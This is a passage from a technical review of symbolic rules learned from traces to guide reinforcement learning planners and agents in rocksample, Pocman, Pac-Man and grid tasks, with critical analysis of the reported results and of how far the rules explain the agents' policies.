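Meli and colleagues applied the rules more strictly in another planner, DESPOT. DESPOT needs a default policy to estimate a lower bound on a situation's value, and they restricted this policy to actions the rules suggested. When the planner had no other useful estimate, the learned rule raised its return in Pocman from 2.67 to 53.42, but the poor rules in rocksample lowered its return significantly.

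More data didn't always give better guidance. Rules learned from 60% of the rocksample runs were closer in wording to the final rules than those learned from 40%, yet they guided the planner worse. The 60% rules made a target of any unsampled rock with *at most* an 80% chance of being valuable, including rocks that were almost certainly worthless.

### Relearning rules during Q-learning

POMCP plans with a simulator, whereas a Q-learning agent learns action values from experience. The Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. In an early test on Pac-Man, *Towards neurosymbolic RL via inductive learning of answer set programs* limited this random choice to actions suggested by learned rules. The rules came from an agent that had already finished training, which partly explains the higher return, according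 to the paper.

In their 2025 study, Veronese and colleagues instead relearned the rules after every 100 episodes, using only the best three to five. Each example's penalty was the return of its episode, so the learner gave more weight to successful play. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, with five random seeds on each of two maps. One of the final rules on the larger map was:

```
move(Dir) :- ghost_dist_geq(Dir,Dist,4).
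```

The team reads this as moving in a direction if the ghosts there are far enough away. But as written, one distant ghost is enough to satisfy the condition, even if another ghost in the same direction is right next to Pac-Man.

The agent explored in 5% of steps (ε = 0.05). When it explores, it picks a suggested action with probability ρ and one of the others with probability 1 − ρ. If two of the five actions are suggested, random exploration would choose them in 2% of all steps. With ρ = 0.8, this rises to 4%, and the other three actions share the remaining 1%.

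Veronese and colleagues define the confidence ρ by returns rather than coverage, as the average return of the best saved episodes normalised by the average over the whole training. A plain ratio would usually exceed 1, because the best episodes have above-average returns, so the program must scale or cap it. If it capped ρ at 1, exploration would never try an action the rules didn't suggest, and the guidance would no longer be soft.

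The average return roughly doubled on the larger map. Total computing time rose by 28% on that map and by 58% on the smaller one, but the text gives only the larger map's increase, as about 25%. The returns were measured during training, when the agent was still exploring, so part of the gain may come from fewer wasted or fatal random moves. Running both trained agents without exploration would show how much the learned policy itself had improved.

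### Rules for starting and continuing an action

*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* returned to the two planners with rules that cover several steps. It uses the event calculus, a logic for describing when something starts and how long it lasts. An action holds if an init rule starts it, or if it held one step earlier and a contd rule lets it continue. The rules for moving north in rocksample, without their time arguments, were:

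```
init(north)  :- guess(R,V), V > 60, dist(R,D1), D1 > 1,
                delta_y(R,D2), D2 > 0.
contd(north) :- guess(R,V), V > 50, dist(R,D1), D1 < 3,
                delta_y(R,D2), D2 > 0.
```

Here delta_y(R,D2) means that rock R is D2 cells to the north. Suppose a rock is three cells due north and has a 70% chance of being valuable. The init rule applies at distances 3 and 2, and the contd rule applies at distance 1, so the program suggests going north three times. For each of the other three directions, the conditions for starting (init) and continuing (contd) are the same.

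Coverage again determines the rollout weights. The north rules covered 96% of their examples. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier north rule's 65%, because the new examples include only moves that the agent repeated. The lowest coverage was probably the older sampling rule's 65%. If so, with ten actions, going north would have a probability of about 14% when the rules suggest no other action.

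In Rocksample, POMCP's returns were similar to those with single-step rules, and it needed less time per step because it recomputed its suggestions less often. In Pocman, POMCP was again faster, but its returns did not improve.

DESPOT's largest improvement in Pocman was on a small map with aggressive ghosts and little food, from 6.71 with single-step rules to 21.21. However, Meli and colleagues (2024) report 17.56 for what appears to be the same single-step set-up. Against that figure, the improvement is within the margin of error.

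### Deep Q-learning in 2026

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2026) extended soft guidance to agents whose action values come from a neural network. *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) describes the method, in which rules learned on small grids, where training is easy, guide new agents on larger ones. A rule for DoorKey, for example, could be to pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door.

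The rules affect exploration, as in Pac-Man, and also rescale the estimated action values when the agent isn't exploring, so they can change which action the agent considers best. Their influence depends on a confidence level ρ and weakens as ε falls during training. Both papers report better performance than a method based on reward machines, which use a description of the task's subgoals to shape the agent's rewards.

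### What a gain shows about the agent

Rules can help the planner POMCP without describing how it chooses actions. Without guidance, POMCP simulates possible futures and takes the action with the highest average return. It never checks whether a rock's chance of being valuable is at most 50%. Rules containing this threshold still made its search faster, because they summarise which actions tended to work. With 20 rocks on a 20-by-20 grid, the handwritten heuristic, which was not extracted from traces, raised the return even more than the learned rules did.

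When a rule raises an agent's return, the gain can be evidence that the rule doesn't match the agent's policy, because the rule can raise the return only by changing some of the agent's actions. Tappler and colleagues use such gains to find weaknesses in a policy. Their method is also the subject of the talk *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (2026).

The explanation of the Pac-Man agent is also somewhat circular. Veronese and colleagues present the final rules as an explanation of the agent's policy, but they learned those rules from the best 3–5% of episodes, which earlier rules had helped to shape. A fairer test would freeze the trained agent, switch off the guidance, and measure how often the rules match its actions in ordinary new episodes, including those where a ghost catches it.
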